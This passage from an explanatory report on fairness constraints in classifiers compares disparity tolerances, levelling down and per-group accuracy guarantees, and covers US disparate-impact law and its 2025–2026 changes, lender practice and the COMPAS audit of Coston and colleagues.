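Zafar and colleagues saw both patterns when they tested their covariance limit. On the Adult data, every method they compared moved women into the high-income class and men out of it. The Bank data record whether 41,188 clients signed up for a term deposit, and the better-off group is clients under 25 or over 60. The classifiers narrowed this gap only by moving young and old clients out of the positive class, because that lost less accuracy. Young and old clients are probably the smaller group, which would explain the difference between the two datasets.

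This outcome could be bad for the bank as well as for the clients it drops. Zafar and colleagues point out that a bank may care more about finding new subscribers than about losing existing ones. They therefore tried a second formulation, which minimises disparity while limiting how much worse the model may treat each person in the training data:

minimise |covariance(θ)| subject to Lᵢ(θ) ≤ (1 + γᵢ) Lᵢ(θ*) for every person i.

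Here θ* is the unconstrained model, Lᵢ is the training loss on person i, and γᵢ is the largest proportional increase in that loss that the developer will accept. Under the logarithmic loss from the third section, if the unconstrained model gave the person's recorded label a probability of p, the new model must give it at least p^(1 + γᵢ). If γᵢ = 0.5, a probability of 80% can fall only to about 72%, and if γᵢ = 0, it cannot fall at all.

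This floor helps people whose recorded label is positive, but it prevents the model from becoming much more favourable to people whose label is negative. In their experiments, Zafar and colleagues imposed a more direct condition, that the constrained model must still accept everyone in the better-off group whom the unconstrained model accepted.

With this condition, the classifiers narrowed the gap by adding people from both groups to the positive class, presumably because the model does not see group membership, so a boundary that lets in more people from one group also lets in similar people from the other. At the same ratio of selection rates, these classifiers were less accurate than those trained without the condition. In the worked example, leaving group A untouched doubles the accuracy lost at a 5-point tolerance, from 0.8 points to 1.6. The condition covers only people in the training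 data, so a new applicant from the better-off group could still be denied a loan that the unconstrained model would have approved.

### Borderline cases change first

Within a group, the changes fall on people near the cut-off. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, express this as a score for each person:

bias score = (amount by which reversing the decision narrows the gap) ÷ (confidence in the decision).

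The score's denominator is confidence, |2η − 1|, where η is the person's chance of repaying. Confidence equals the expected accuracy lost by reversing the decision. If the lender knows the person's group, the numerator is 1 divided by that group's share of the population, made negative if reversing the decision would widen the gap. Chen and colleagues prove that the most accurate classifier under a limit on the selection gap starts from the unconstrained decisions and reverses every one whose score is above a threshold. In the worked example, the threshold is 12.5 for a 5-point tolerance and 10 for exact parity.

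| Group | Chance of repaying | Unconstrained decision | Bias score | Decision at parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | Approve | 20 | Reject |
| A | 70% | Approve | 5 | Approve |
| A | 45% | Reject | −20 | Reject |
| B | 45% | Reject | 20 | Approve |
| B | 30% | Reject | 5 | Reject |

The group-specific cut-offs produce the same decisions, but the score makes it easier to see that someone in A with an excellent record is safe at any tolerance in this example, and that someone in B with a very poor record gains nothing. Chen and colleagues cite a similar 2017 finding by Bhattacharya and colleagues that reducing the gender gap in university admissions typically disadvantages applicants with borderline academic ability.

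A borderline score may mostly reflect how little the lender knows about an applicant. If the lender knows only that someone belongs to A, it estimates their chance of repaying at A's base rate of 60%, which is also A's cut-off at parity. People with short credit histories could therefore be among the first to lose loans in A and to gain them in B.

When the lender does not see a person's group, the score uses the probability that the person belongs to each group, given their other details. In the third section's postcode example, everyone with an A-type postcode and a 55% chance of repaying has a score of 12, including members of B, so some members of B lose loans.

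With a single limit on selection rates, tightening the tolerance lowers the threshold, so more decisions change and none change back. Equalized odds limits two gaps, so each person has one score for the true positive gap and another for the false positive gap. The rule reverses a decision when a weighted sum of the two scores exceeds 1. The weights change with the tolerance, so tightening it can also restore decisions that were reversed. On artificial data, Chen and colleagues found that some decisions reversed at a tolerance of 15 points returned to their original values at 1 point. An applicant who would get a loan without any limit could therefore be denied under a moderate limit and approved again under a strict one.

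### Levelling down

Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making the better-off group, or every group, worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many common fairness methods do this, and that the field's habit of defining fairness as a small gap hides it. One of their examples is an imagined cancer-screening system. Suppose such a system detects 90 of every 100 cancers in group A and 75 of every 100 in group B. A developer could close the gap by making the system miss 15 more of every 100 cancers in A. The system would then satisfy equal opportunity exactly without helping any patient in B.

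Levelling down also occurs outside thought experiments. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite work by Zietlow and colleagues in which recall (the true positive rate) fell in every group. Some methods level down by design. One method, described in the third section, brings a group to its target error rates by replacing some of the model's decisions with random ones.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the limit on the gap with a minimum rate that every group must reach. For the true positive rate, the problem becomes

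minimise error(f) subject to TPR(g) ≥ m for every group g.

They demonstrate such constraints on the Adult data. In the worked example, a minimum of 70% requires a cut-off of about 0.44 for group B and no change for group A.

| Requirement | TPR in A | TPR in B | Gap | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 61% | 17 points | 0 |
| TPR of at least 70% in each group | 78% | 70% | 8 points | 0.24 points |
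| TPR gap of at most 8 points | 75% | 67% | 8 points | 0.15 points |

The minimum rate gives both groups a higher true positive rate than the tolerance does, with the same gap between them, but accuracy is slightly lower and more loans end in default. A minimum rate also doesn't limit the gap. A lender that approved 95% of would-be repayers in A and 70% in B would comply. Like a disparity limit, a minimum rate alone allows a lender to approve everyone.

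The levelling-down objection is much weaker when the number of positive decisions is fixed. If an employer has 100 jobs to fill, every job that group A loses goes to group B. The employer can't raise both groups' selection rates and can only divide the jobs differently. The objection is strongest in cases like screening, where a correct diagnosis for one patient usually takes nothing away from another. Lending falls in between, depending on whether the lender's capital is limited.

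Some philosophers defend equal rates because they think an institution owes people equal treatment, whether or not it improves anyone's outcome. If a court detains innocent people from one group twice as often as those from another, the first group has a complaint against the court. This explains well why the gap is objectionable, but it is a poor argument for detaining more innocent people from the second group, because the court could also answer the complaint by improving its predictions for the first group or by dropping the classifier.

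Equality may also have indirect benefits. A visibly unequal system can stigmatise the group it serves worse, so closing the gap might help that group even if its error rate stays the same. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider justifications of this kind but note that levelling down can itself cause stigma and weaken solidarity. They find that researchers in the field do not do the measurement, reporting or analysis needed to justify levelling down. It seems fair to require a developer who wants to make screening worse for one group to show who benefits.

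### Guarantees for each group

Other designs protect groups by comparing each group's results with what it would have had otherwise. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, start from the medical principles of doing the best one can and doing no harm. They train separate models for different groups and require two things:

- Rationality: each group's model is at least as accurate for that group as a pooled model that ignores group membership.
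- Envy-freeness: each group's model is at least as accurate for that group as any other group's model would be.

Their motivating example has two groups of about 600 people, A and B, in which the same features predict opposite outcomes. The best pooled model fits A because A is slightly larger, so its error rate is about 33% for A and 67% for B. Requiring the pooled model to be equally accurate for both groups gives each a 50% error rate, while training a separate model for each group gives each 33%. The parity requirement therefore helps B and harms A compared with the pooled model, and leaves both groups far worse off than separate models would.

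Separate models can harm a group with few records, so Ustun and colleagues split the population only where the data support it. Their algorithm divides people by one attribute at a time, such as sex and then age, and trains a model for each branch. It then checks both requirements on held-out data with a test that counts the cases only one of two models classifies correctly. It discards any set of models that fails.

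On five datasets, the main method produced no statistically significant violations of either requirement on test data, while the alternatives produced up to three on a single dataset. On data for diagnosing sleep apnea, one group's accuracy was 30.8 points higher than with the pooled model. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank by 6.8 points on those data but grew by 1.9 points on the Adult dataset. The two requirements allow the gap to grow.

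The check is more likely to miss harm in small groups, because it assumes that a group's model is acceptable unless the data show otherwise, and a small group rarely provides strong evidence. Ustun and colleagues also prove a sufficient sample size for the guarantees, but it is very large. With two groups, 1,000 candidate models and 95% confidence, this bound requires about 185,000 people in a group whose model looks 5 points better for it than any alternative.

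Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, cap each group's accuracy loss in a different setting. Developers often prune a neural network, deleting most of its parameters so that it can run on a phone. Overall accuracy may barely change while accuracy for a small group falls sharply. They require

(accuracy lost in group g) − (accuracy lost overall) ≤ ε for every group g.

Their algorithm resembles the game between a learner and multipliers in the third section. It trains on small batches that may contain almost nobody from a small group, so it also stores whether the model correctly classified the most recent members of each group.

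The table shows results for a network that classifies face photographs by race. Each group is a combination of race and gender, and ε is set to 3 points. The last two columns give the largest excess loss in any group.

| Parameters removed | Training after pruning | Training photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Ordinary | 10.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 90% | With caps | 1.0 point | 2.3 points |
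| 92.5% | Ordinary | 30.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 92.5% | With caps | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |

The caps worked well on the training photographs but made little difference on new ones. With 100 image classes as the groups and a cap of 2 points, the largest excess loss in training was 1.6 points. On new images it was 13.8 points, compared with 14.3 without caps. Hashemizadeh and colleagues conclude that every method they tested, including their own, fails to mitigate these disparities on unseen data. The networks were over 90% accurate on the training photographs and about 80% on new ones, so their training accuracy was a poor guide to their later accuracy for each group.

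This cap is also relative to the overall drop in accuracy. If pruning lowers overall accuracy by 10 points, a group may lose 13 points without exceeding a 3-point limit.

Guarantees based on accuracy suit decisions where people want the right answer, such as a diagnosis. They suit loans less well, because most applicants want approval whether or not the model's prediction is correct. In this section's first table, a one-point cap on each group's accuracy loss would rule out the policy that only adds approvals in B, since B's accuracy falls by 3.2 points, but would allow the policy that takes 100 loans from A and gives 100 to B. Ustun and colleagues themselves regard parity as appropriate for decisions such as hiring and sentencing.

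### Gaps inside the groups

Even when two groups have equal selection rates, their subgroups may not. Suppose a lender approves half the applicants in each group, and each group contains 500 women and 500 men.

| | Women approved | Men approved | Everyone approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 350 of 500 (70%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Group B | 150 of 500 (30%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
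| Both groups | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |

The gap is zero between A and B and between women and men. But women in B are 40 percentage points less likely to get a loan than women in A, and men in A are 40 points less likely than men in B. Researchers call this pattern fairness gerrymandering.

The order in which decisions change can produce a milder version of this pattern. If many men in B are just below the cut-off and most women in B are far below it, the most accurate way to raise B's selection rate is to approve those men. This closes the gap between A and B without changing the decisions for women in B.

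Limiting several gaps at once does not solve the problem if each limit covers only one attribute. Zafar and colleagues limited the covariance for gender and race together on the Adult data. With a modest loss of accuracy, selection rates became nearly equal across genders and across races, except for the race category "Other", which makes up 0.8% of the records. Those limits would still permit the pattern in the table, because none applies to a combination of race and gender. Ustun and colleagues saw a related problem on Adult when they used another method to train separate models for men and women. Some of the 12 groups defined by gender, immigration status and marital status would have been better served by the other gender's model.

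A developer can treat every combination of attributes as its own group, but each added attribute leaves fewer people in each group. Three attributes with two values each make eight groups, and five make 32. With 200 people in each subgroup, the allowance for sampling error from the previous section is 8.2 points, so the lender could not confirm that two subgroups meet a 5-point tolerance even if their measured selection rates were identical.

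## Where do tolerances come from in law and practice?

The 5- and 10-point tolerances in the examples are illustrative round numbers. The law gives organisations little help in choosing a tolerance for actual use. US employment guidelines include the well-known four-fifths rule, but crossing that threshold only prompts further inquiry. Lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, but their regulators have not given them a number, so they choose their own.

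### The four-fifths rule

The rule dates from 25 August 1978, when four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), a shared standard for hiring tests and other ways of choosing workers. One of the four was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. The guidelines compare every group with the group that has the highest selection rate:

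impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate.

The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate that disadvantages a group. If an employer hires 50% of applicants from group A, 42% from B and 36% from C, the ratios relative to group A's rate are 0.84 for B and 0.72 for C, so only C falls below the threshold.

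In the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)*, the agencies call the ratio a rule of thumb for directing enforcement towards serious discrepancies, not a legal definition. They did not mean it to settle whether an employer had discriminated.

An even-handed employer can fall below the 80% threshold by chance alone. If two groups have 50 applicants each and everyone has the same 20% chance of being hired, one group's selection rate will be under 80% of the other's more than half the time. With 1,000 applicants per group, this happens about 1% of the time. The guidelines therefore let agencies disregard a low ratio that is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

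Under the guidelines, a difference can still count as adverse impact when the ratio is above 0.8, if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. An employer that hires 50% of 10,000 applicants from A and 44% of 10,000 from B has a ratio of 0.88, but a 6-point difference between groups that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

If a selection process has an adverse impact, an employer can still keep it by producing evidence that it measures or predicts job performance, which is called validation. Ogletree Deakins, a US employment law firm, describes validation as the guidelines' real safe harbour.

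### The three steps of a disparate impact case

A disparate impact claim challenges a practice that applies the same rule to everyone but disadvantages one group. The Supreme Court first accepted such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disadvantaged black workers. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination.

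The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the steps that a case now follows:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice, such as a classifier that screens applications, causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
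3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

A low impact ratio therefore helps with the first step but doesn't decide the case. In New Haven, Connecticut, for example, Black and Hispanic firefighters passed a promotion exam at about half the rate of white firefighters, far below four-fifths, and the city threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that throwing them out was itself discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that using them would have made it liable.

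Employers also have less freedom than the lenders in earlier sections to choose how they meet a tolerance. The 1991 act forbids them to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, which rules out the group-specific thresholds that would reduce accuracy the least.

The second step depends heavily on what "business necessity" means, which Title VII does not define. Under the guidelines, an employer that validates a test by its correlation with job performance must document 34 "essential" items. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the employer need only show that the practice is a rational, convenient or helpful way to serve a valid purpose, and the Office presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. On this reading, almost any classifier with a plausible link to the job would pass the second step.

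The third step would also become harder for the person suing. The alternative would have to be as effective as the current practice and cost the employer no more, and the claim would fail if either point were reasonably debatable. An employer could then defend a large gap by showing that narrowing it might lower accuracy slightly.

### What US agencies have stopped enforcing

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and other agencies to deprioritise disparate impact claims (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so whether a protection remains depends on whether Congress or an agency created it.

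In employment, protection against disparate impact comes from Congress. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that this opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation.

The EEOC planned to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines in two parts, according to its regulatory agenda, which Ogletree Deakins analysed in July. The first part would withdraw the interpretive guidelines, including the validation framework, through a final rule planned for November 2026 and taking effect in January 2027. The second part would end the duty to keep records by race, sex and ethnicity. It was still at the proposal stage and had yet to go through public comment.

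Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the EEOC had submitted for White House review a rescission of decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring. That description matches the Uniform Guidelines, and the timing suggests that the rescission covers their interpretive part. The EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December 2026, so the four-fifths rule was probably still in force.

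According to the EEOC's agenda entry, the change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines, though some are making their own changes. In July, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims whatever happens to the guidelines, because Title VII has not changed. Ogletree Deakins therefore advises employers to keep their validation records, which courts may still find persuasive.

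Lending has followed a similar course. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which examines lenders, first stopped reviewing them for bias on statistical evidence alone. It then finalised a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, note that the rule does not settle what the act prohibits, and that courts have consistently found that the act covers disparate impact. Borrowers can still sue under the act and, for mortgages, under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 to include disparate impact.

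The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, gave up disparate impact cases on 7 August 2026. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the agency said such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

The change is greater for organisations that receive federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers them, but Congress never added disparate impact to it, so the protection rested on agency regulations. The Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations in December 2025, and the Transportation Department followed in June 2026. Once an agency has removed its rules, Title VI offers little basis for challenging an unintended disparity.

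### The dispute over disparate impact

The Office of Legal Counsel argues mainly that disparate impact liability pushes employers to discriminate. Nearly every hiring practice produces unequal results for some group, so an employer that wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to adjust its decisions by race. The Office also argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. It would allow unequal results to be used only as evidence that an employer probably intended to discriminate.

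It also argues that changing a race-neutral practice to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination against the group that loses from the change. If courts agreed, an employer could break the law by training a classifier with the methods in earlier sections to meet a tolerance on racial selection rates, even if race was not an input to the classifier.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the law's test for any screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, is a sensible one. AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain, and their data may not represent all workers. A law that covers only intentional discrimination is poorly suited to such tools. The manager in the fifth section's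 example may have been biased, but an employer that trained a classifier on that manager's ratings in good faith would not have intended to discriminate.

The Office of Legal Counsel calls the guidelines a qualified mandate for racial proportionality. That seems too strong, because an employer with an impact ratio of 0.5 could comply by showing that its test predicted performance. The objection has more force in practice, since an employer that finds validation too expensive may adjust its selection rates instead. Cheaper ways of showing that a classifier predicts job performance would answer much of the objection while keeping the doctrine.

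### Audit rules without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so the audit can detect some of the subgroup gaps described in the previous section. But the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the figure might help someone bring a disparate impact claim. Black and colleagues mention several studies that looked for weaknesses in the law that might explain its lack of effect.

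The EU AI Act also sets no maximum disparity. It classes many hiring and credit-scoring systems as high-risk and requires their providers to examine training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Providers must therefore do more than measure bias, but they still have to decide how large a gap to allow.

### What lenders do without a number

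Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators who work in or around US lending. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance, but the teams' work varied widely. One engineer was not sure they had seen any two institutions handle bias testing and the allowable loss of performance in exactly the same way.

Participants named three main measures of disparity:

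- The adverse impact ratio compares approval rates, as the four-fifths rule does.
- The standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.
- Marginal effects express how much a person's chance of approval differs with group membership.

Lenders look for disparities that are both statistically and practically significant, but each sets its own threshold for further analysis. One lawyer's institution compared a model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and rated the model low-risk if it did not worsen existing differences. That test does not limit the approval gap. The lender in the second section's worked example would pass with a 25-point gap, because its predictions match each group's true repayment rate.

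The measurements are also less certain than they look. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally do not know their applicants' race and estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates can distort the measured gap, and collecting more applications does not remove the distortion.

When a model shows a disparate impact, many lenders search for a less discriminatory alternative. Most participants described removing one input at a time and retraining. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the least disparate one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the original's. Other firms accepted no loss. One participant described modellers who would reject an alternative with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.49 when the original's was 0.50. This statistic measures how well a model separates people who default from people who repay. Another participant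 had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

These policies lead to very different approval gaps. In the worked example, a lender that accepts no loss of accuracy would keep the whole 25-point gap. A lender willing to lose 1% of its accuracy, or about 0.7 points, could reduce the gap to about 6 points, and one willing to lose 2% could eliminate it. These figures assume group-specific cut-offs, which lenders avoid because they fear liability for treating people differently by race, so a real lender would reduce the gap less for the same loss of accuracy.

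Two participants complained that firms refuse any loss in performance to reduce group disparities but tolerate losses for other reasons. One gave the example of a firm that lets a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. A lender that considers such a decline harmless should have to explain why a smaller one is unacceptable when it narrows a gap between groups.

The business side usually makes the final decision. Participants described negotiations between staff who wanted to protect performance and staff who wanted to reduce disparity, with no agreed rule for settling them. Executives could reject a less discriminatory model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. Several participants wanted regulators to set a numerical tolerance. Others valued the freedom to try better methods, which detailed rules might have prevented. A regulator could satisfy both groups by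 setting the tolerance and letting firms choose the method.

Black and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through their own networks and did not speak to smaller lenders or state regulators, so they cannot say how common each policy is. They also conducted the interviews before the CFPB changed its rule. Participants said regulators' examinations motivated their work more than the risk of lawsuits did, so lenders may now do less of it even though borrowers can still sue.

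### Choosing a tolerance from the curve

An organisation that has to choose its own tolerance can at least make the choice explicit. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the measure and the groups before looking at results, so that nobody can pick the measure on which the model happens to look best.
2. Plot the best performance at a range of tolerances, with error bars, using data that played no part in training.
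3. Translate the gap into people who gain or lose, and the performance into money or harm.
4. Tighten the tolerance until closing one more point of the gap is no longer worth what it costs.

The right measure depends on which type of error does the harm. For example, a November 2025 proposal for criminal justice would keep the gap in false negative rates between groups within a small tolerance instead of requiring exact equality.

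Suppose the lender in the worked example has 1,000 applicants in each group, earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each loan that is not repaid. Its most profitable cut-off is still one half. The table shows what each tolerance on the selection gap would mean.

| Tolerance | Impact ratio | Loans moved from A to B | Profit | Cost of the last point closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points or more | 0.60 | 0 | $425,000 | $0 |
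| 11 points | 0.80 | 69 | $417,300 | $1,100 |
| 5 points | 0.90 | 100 | $409,000 | $1,600 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 125 | $400,000 | $2,000 |

At a tolerance of 5 points, 100 people in A lose loans, of whom 54 would have repaid. Another 100 people in B gain loans, of whom 46 repay. The other 54 default, which can damage their credit records, so not everyone in B who gets a loan is better off. The lender gives up $16,000, or about 4% of its profit. Someone has to decide whether the smaller gap is worth that much, and choosing 5 points amounts to valuing the last point removed from the gap at about $1,600 for every 2,000 applicants.

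The error bars matter because these costs are hard to measure. If the lender compares its unconstrained rule with the 5-point rule on only 2,000 test cases, the measured loss of profit has a standard deviation of about $14,000, almost as large as the loss. With 200,000 cases, the standard deviation falls to about $1,400 per 2,000 applicants. The selection gap is also uncertain, so with data on 3,400 people per group, the lender has to train to a gap of 3 points to promise one of 5, as the sixth section showed. This lowers its profit by another $3,400.

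In this example, the four-fifths rule corresponds to a gap of 11 points. The accuracy lost with each further one-point reduction rises steadily on both sides of that gap, so the curve gives no reason to stop at 0.80. With coarser data, the curve may bend sharply where the next reduction would require the lender to reverse much clearer decisions. Such a bend is a better place to stop than a round number, provided it still appears when the lender repeats the analysis on new data.

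## Should disparity or accuracy be guaranteed?

An organisation that has plotted its trade-off curve still has to decide which quantity to guarantee. It can keep disparity within a tolerance δ and accept the resulting accuracy, or limit the loss of accuracy to a stated amount and accept the remaining disparity.

Zafar and colleagues wrote the second promise as a training problem alongside their covariance limit:

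minimise |covariance(θ)| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*).

L is the training loss over everyone in the data, θ* is the unconstrained classifier, and γ is the largest proportional increase in loss that the developer will accept. Zafar and colleagues had US discrimination law in mind, which they read as letting an employer keep only as much disparity as its performance needs require.

Training loss is a poor measure of accuracy. If a model gives everyone's true label a probability of 51%, every decision is right. Lowering that probability to 49% makes every decision wrong but raises the logarithmic loss by only 6%. Lowering it from 90% to 60% changes no decisions but raises the loss almost fivefold. Zafar and colleagues also write that γ = 0 gives maximum fairness with no loss of accuracy, but logistic regression normally has a single best fit, so γ = 0 returns the unconstrained classifier.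 A firm that wants to guarantee accuracy should cap the number of mistakes on data held back from training.

### Reading the curve in both directions

If the developer can find the most accurate classifier at every tolerance, the two commitments lead to the same set of classifiers. Below the starting gap, each tighter tolerance strictly lowers the best achievable accuracy, so each level of accuracy corresponds to exactly one gap. In the second section's worked example, the accuracy cost was 0.2(0.25 − δ)². Solving for δ gives the smallest gap for a permitted accuracy loss of c:

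δ = 0.25 − √(5c), for c up to 0.0125.

The table also shows the equivalent γ when the cap applies to the lender's error rate of 28.75% instead of its training loss.

| Accuracy the lender may lose | Equivalent γ | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 points |
| 0.01 points | 0.03% | 22.8 points |
| 0.1 points | 0.35% | 18 points |
| 0.5 points | 1.7% | 9 points |
| 1.25 points | 4.3% | 0 |

A guarantee of no accuracy loss prevents the lender from making even the first one-point reduction in the gap. That reduction adds only about two mistakes per 100,000 applicants, fewer than any later one.

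How much a lender can reduce disparity while guaranteeing accuracy depends on the baseline for that guarantee. The fifth section's cautious lender, with a cut-off of 0.6 for everyone, had 70% accuracy and a 25-point gap. It can close the gap completely if it promises to be no less accurate than its current model, but it cannot narrow the gap at all if the baseline is the best unconstrained classifier. A firm could therefore make a promise of no lost accuracy sound demanding or lenient through its choice of baseline.

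Whether disparity or accuracy is guaranteed, the other remains uncertain until someone has measured the tradeoff curve. The table applies both guarantees to three lenders from earlier sections.

| Lender | Gap without a limit | Accuracy lost under a 5-point disparity target | Gap left if accuracy may fall by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second section's worked example | 25 points | 0.8 points | 2.6 points |
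| First section's lender | 20 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| Lender with perfect foresight | 20 points | 7.5 points | 18 points |

A regulator that imposes one disparity target on all three lenders knows how much disparity applicants will face, but not how much accuracy will be lost. If it imposes one accuracy guarantee instead, it knows the loss in accuracy, but the remaining gap could be anywhere from under 3 points to 18. A proportional cap on errors would never let the lender with perfect foresight narrow its gap, whatever the value of γ, because that lender makes no errors and any percentage of zero is zero.

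### Why promise a small gap?

One reason not to guarantee accuracy is that the measured accuracy may be wrong. The employer in the fifth section trained a classifier on a manager's biased ratings. Switching to the rule that was ten points more accurate on true performance reduced accuracy on the ratings by 3.3 points. A guarantee of no loss in accuracy on the ratings would therefore have kept a classifier that rejected everyone in group B. In *Consider the Alternatives*, Rothblum and Yona (2021) argue that insisting on near-optimal accuracy is itself a value judgement, because every highly accurate model may be unfair when the data are badly biased.

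Defenders of an accuracy guarantee can reply that the employer would see the same 3.3-point loss if the manager's ratings were right. That is a good reply when nobody has evidence of bias in the labels, but it is much weaker when the label is a human opinion or an arrest record and outside evidence suggests that the people who produced it treated groups differently.

Small differences in accuracy are also hard to distinguish from noise. In the worked example, narrowing the gap from 25 points to 18 lowers accuracy by 0.1 points and changes 3.5% of decisions. Measuring that loss with a standard error of 0.05 points would take about 140,000 test cases. If a lender has 2,000 test cases and rejects a less disparate model over 0.1 points, it is acting on a difference it can't measure. But a loss too small to measure can still be real. Over ten million decisions, a loss of 0.1 points means 10,000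 more mistakes. Noise is therefore a reason to tolerate losses that would be unimportant if real, and the firm still has to say how large a loss it considers unimportant.

An aggressive target also provides the safety margin for new data described in the sixth section. Under a no-loss guarantee, a lender couldn't give up any accuracy to get that margin.

### Why promise accuracy instead?

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) gives a practical reason for guaranteeing accuracy. A lender may not know what difference in average risk scores between groups is acceptable, but it can easily state an acceptable average default rate. People who run an institution usually know from experience how a given loss of performance affects it, but they rarely have comparable experience with disparities between groups.

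A stronger argument for guaranteeing accuracy is that mistakes hurt the people the classifier judges, including borrowers who default on loans they got under a disparity target. An accuracy guarantee limits the total number of mistakes, but it does little to protect individuals. In the worked example, a lender allowed to lose half a point of accuracy would still take loans away from 79 of every 1,000 applicants in group A.

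The argument from harm is most persuasive when one kind of mistake can injure or kill someone, but overall accuracy is the wrong thing to guarantee in these cases. In the fourth section's bail illustration, a 9% rise in violent crime corresponded to a drop of only 1.3 points in accuracy, so a guarantee to lose no more than 1.5 points would have allowed it. A county or hospital should cap the harm itself, such as violent crimes or missed cancers. It can then minimise disparity within that cap, preferably without levelling down.

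Unequal base rates may also justify a gap in selection rates, since even a lender with perfect foresight would have to make mistakes to close it. Zafar and colleagues accept that reliable labels, when available, can explain such a gap, and that a measure based on error rates may be more suitable. This is more a reason to change the measure than to abandon targets, because the lender with perfect foresight already meets the strictest possible target on true positive rates.

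Finally, a group target may itself count as discrimination, as the Office of Legal Counsel argues. An accuracy guarantee doesn't fully avoid this objection, because the firm still chooses among models by comparing their racial gaps. But its choice is easier to defend because, unlike a firm that gave up several points of accuracy to reach a target, it can argue that the model it adopted serves the business about as well as the one it rejected.

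### Searching among equally good models

Coston and colleagues used the accuracy guarantee to audit existing models. They allow a loss slightly above the existing model's and find the smallest and largest disparities among all models of a given type that stay within that limit. Their algorithm adapts the reweighting game from the third section so that the multiplier penalizes excess loss instead of excess disparity. An auditor needs to know only the existing model's average loss, not its individual predictions.

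They used the tool to compare COMPAS with logistic regressions based only on a defendant's age and number of prior offences. The regressions had to come within 1% of COMPAS's loss on the training data. The table shows how much higher the average predicted risk was for black defendants than for white defendants, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defendants compared | Lowest gap among comparable models | Highest gap among comparable models | COMPAS |
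|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

On all three comparisons, COMPAS had a wider gap than any comparable model. A court could therefore have narrowed the gap considerably without losing predictive performance. But in the last two rows every comparable model still had a gap, so an accuracy guarantee could not have brought either gap to zero with these inputs and this type of model. The data leave out defendants who stayed in jail, and Coston and colleagues did not correct for that.

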